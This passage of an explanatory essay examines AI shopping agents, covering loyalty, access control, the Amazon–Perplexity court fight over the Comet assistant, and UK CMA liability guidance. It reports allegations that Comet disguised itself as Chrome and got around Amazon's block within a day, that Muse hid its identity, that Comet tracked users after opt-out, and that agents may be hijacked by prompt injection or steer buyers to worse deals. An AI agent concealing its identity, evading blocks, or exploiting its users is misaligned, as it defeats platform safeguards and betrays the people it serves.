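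Cost also makes access unequal. If advocates differ in quality, people who can afford the best ones may gain at the expense of everyone else, whereas a verified battery reading protects every buyer equally. Public computing power and open models would improve the agents available to poorer users, but wealthier users could still buy better ones. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that a user could tell her agent to deal only with equally capable agents. That would protect a weak agent from stronger bargainers, but it would leave fewer sellers to choose from, and someone would have to certify each agent's capability.

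Users also need a way to tell whether an advocate is loyal. Kapoor and colleagues concede that an advocate's maker might later change direction, and that researchers are far from solving the technical problem of loyalty. A dispute over Comet, a browser with a shopping assistant made by the AI search company Perplexity, illustrates the concern. CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature* reports a proposed class action from November 2026, in which the plaintiffs allege that Comet recorded which websites they visited after they had turned off tracking. Perplexity did not immediately comment.

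The hardest problem for the proposal is keeping out abusive agents. Unless a platform can block agents, it can't stop one hijacked by prompt injection, or accounts like those that flooded Moltbook with spam. Kapoor and colleagues would give access to "appropriately authorized" agents, but somebody has to decide which ones qualify. If the platform decides, it can exclude competitors, and if an outside body decides, the platform has to rely on that body's checks.

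### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon and Perplexity have been fighting over who decides whether the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser can use Amazon. The assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser. He wrote that Amazon had blocked the assistant in August and that Perplexity had released a version that got around the block within 24 hours.

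Kaba said this harmed customers because the assistant was vulnerable to prompt injection and phishing, which put their data at risk. Kaba also said it might fail to choose the best price or delivery method and didn't let customers add products to existing deliveries.

Amazon sued on 4 November. Perplexity called Amazon's legal threat "a bully tactic", according to Semafor's *Perplexity cries ‘bully’ over Amazon’s legal threats* (2025), and argued that Amazon cared more about advertising and upselling than about its customers. Amazon was also working on similar shopping tools. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* puts Amazon's annual advertising revenue at $56 billion. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* quotes Perplexity's remark that AI agents "don't have eyeballs" to see the advertisements. FindLaw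 reports that Amazon denied that this was its motive and said it was worried about a "degraded shopping experience".

Amazon could be acting out of both protection and self-interest. If agents identify themselves, Amazon can block a hijacked one, but it can also block a competitor's. Kaba's letter demanded that Perplexity identify its agents and respect whatever Amazon decided about them, so Amazon could still refuse an agent that passed every security test. Published entry standards that also applied to Amazon's own agents would make it easier to tell protection from self-interest.

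On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that her preliminary injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had collected. According to Ballard Spahr (2026), the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals paused the order while it considered an appeal, so the ban never took effect.

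On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) explains that the law applies to a person who accesses a computer. The court considered the assistant a tool, so the user was the one accessing Amazon. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. Judge Milan Smith wrote in the court's opinion that an injunction "would impair consumer choice" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

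The ruling covers only access under the hacking laws on the facts before the court, so it does not give users a general right to bring their own agents. The court says in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, says in McCarthy's article that website operators need the power to refuse access so they can fend off attacks, but that they will also claim more of this power than they need.

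Amazon asked the court to reconsider. According to MLex (2026), it argued that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

Later that month, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had just blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a message that an unauthorised agent violated Amazon's terms. Amazon said Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said Muse could use passwords without seeing them.

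The case against Perplexity continues in the lower court. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December that the judge had dismissed parts of the amended lawsuit but allowed the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed.

### Who answers for an agent's purchases?

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) warned in March 2026 that AI agents could steer people towards worse deals to benefit the companies behind them, according to *UK Regulator Warns AI Agents May Exploit Consumers, Not Protect Them* (2026), a summary of press coverage. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) states that a business is as responsible for its AI agent as for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. A business that breaks consumer protection law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide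 turnover and may have to compensate customers.

If a shop's agent falsely calls a battery new, the shop is therefore responsible for the claim. The guidance is for businesses, so it helps the laptop buyer less if the seller is a private individual.

The CMA's guidance also covers a company whose agent finds deals for customers. The company should disclose how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. A marketplace whose agent favoured the marketplace's own laptops would have to disclose this. Disclosure would help a buyer decide whether to trust the agent, but it wouldn't prevent the favouritism.

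The guidance does not specify who bears the loss when a consumer's own agent makes a bad purchase. Suppose the seller describes the worn laptop accurately and the buyer's agent still pays $600 for it. The seller has not misled anyone, and the buyer may struggle to show that the agent's supplier did anything wrong beyond providing a poor negotiator.

US law is also unsettled. The Ninth Circuit treated the user as the one who accesses Amazon, and Goldman notes that Amazon could therefore bring claims against its own customers. The court expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for its assistant's actions under other laws, including for damages.
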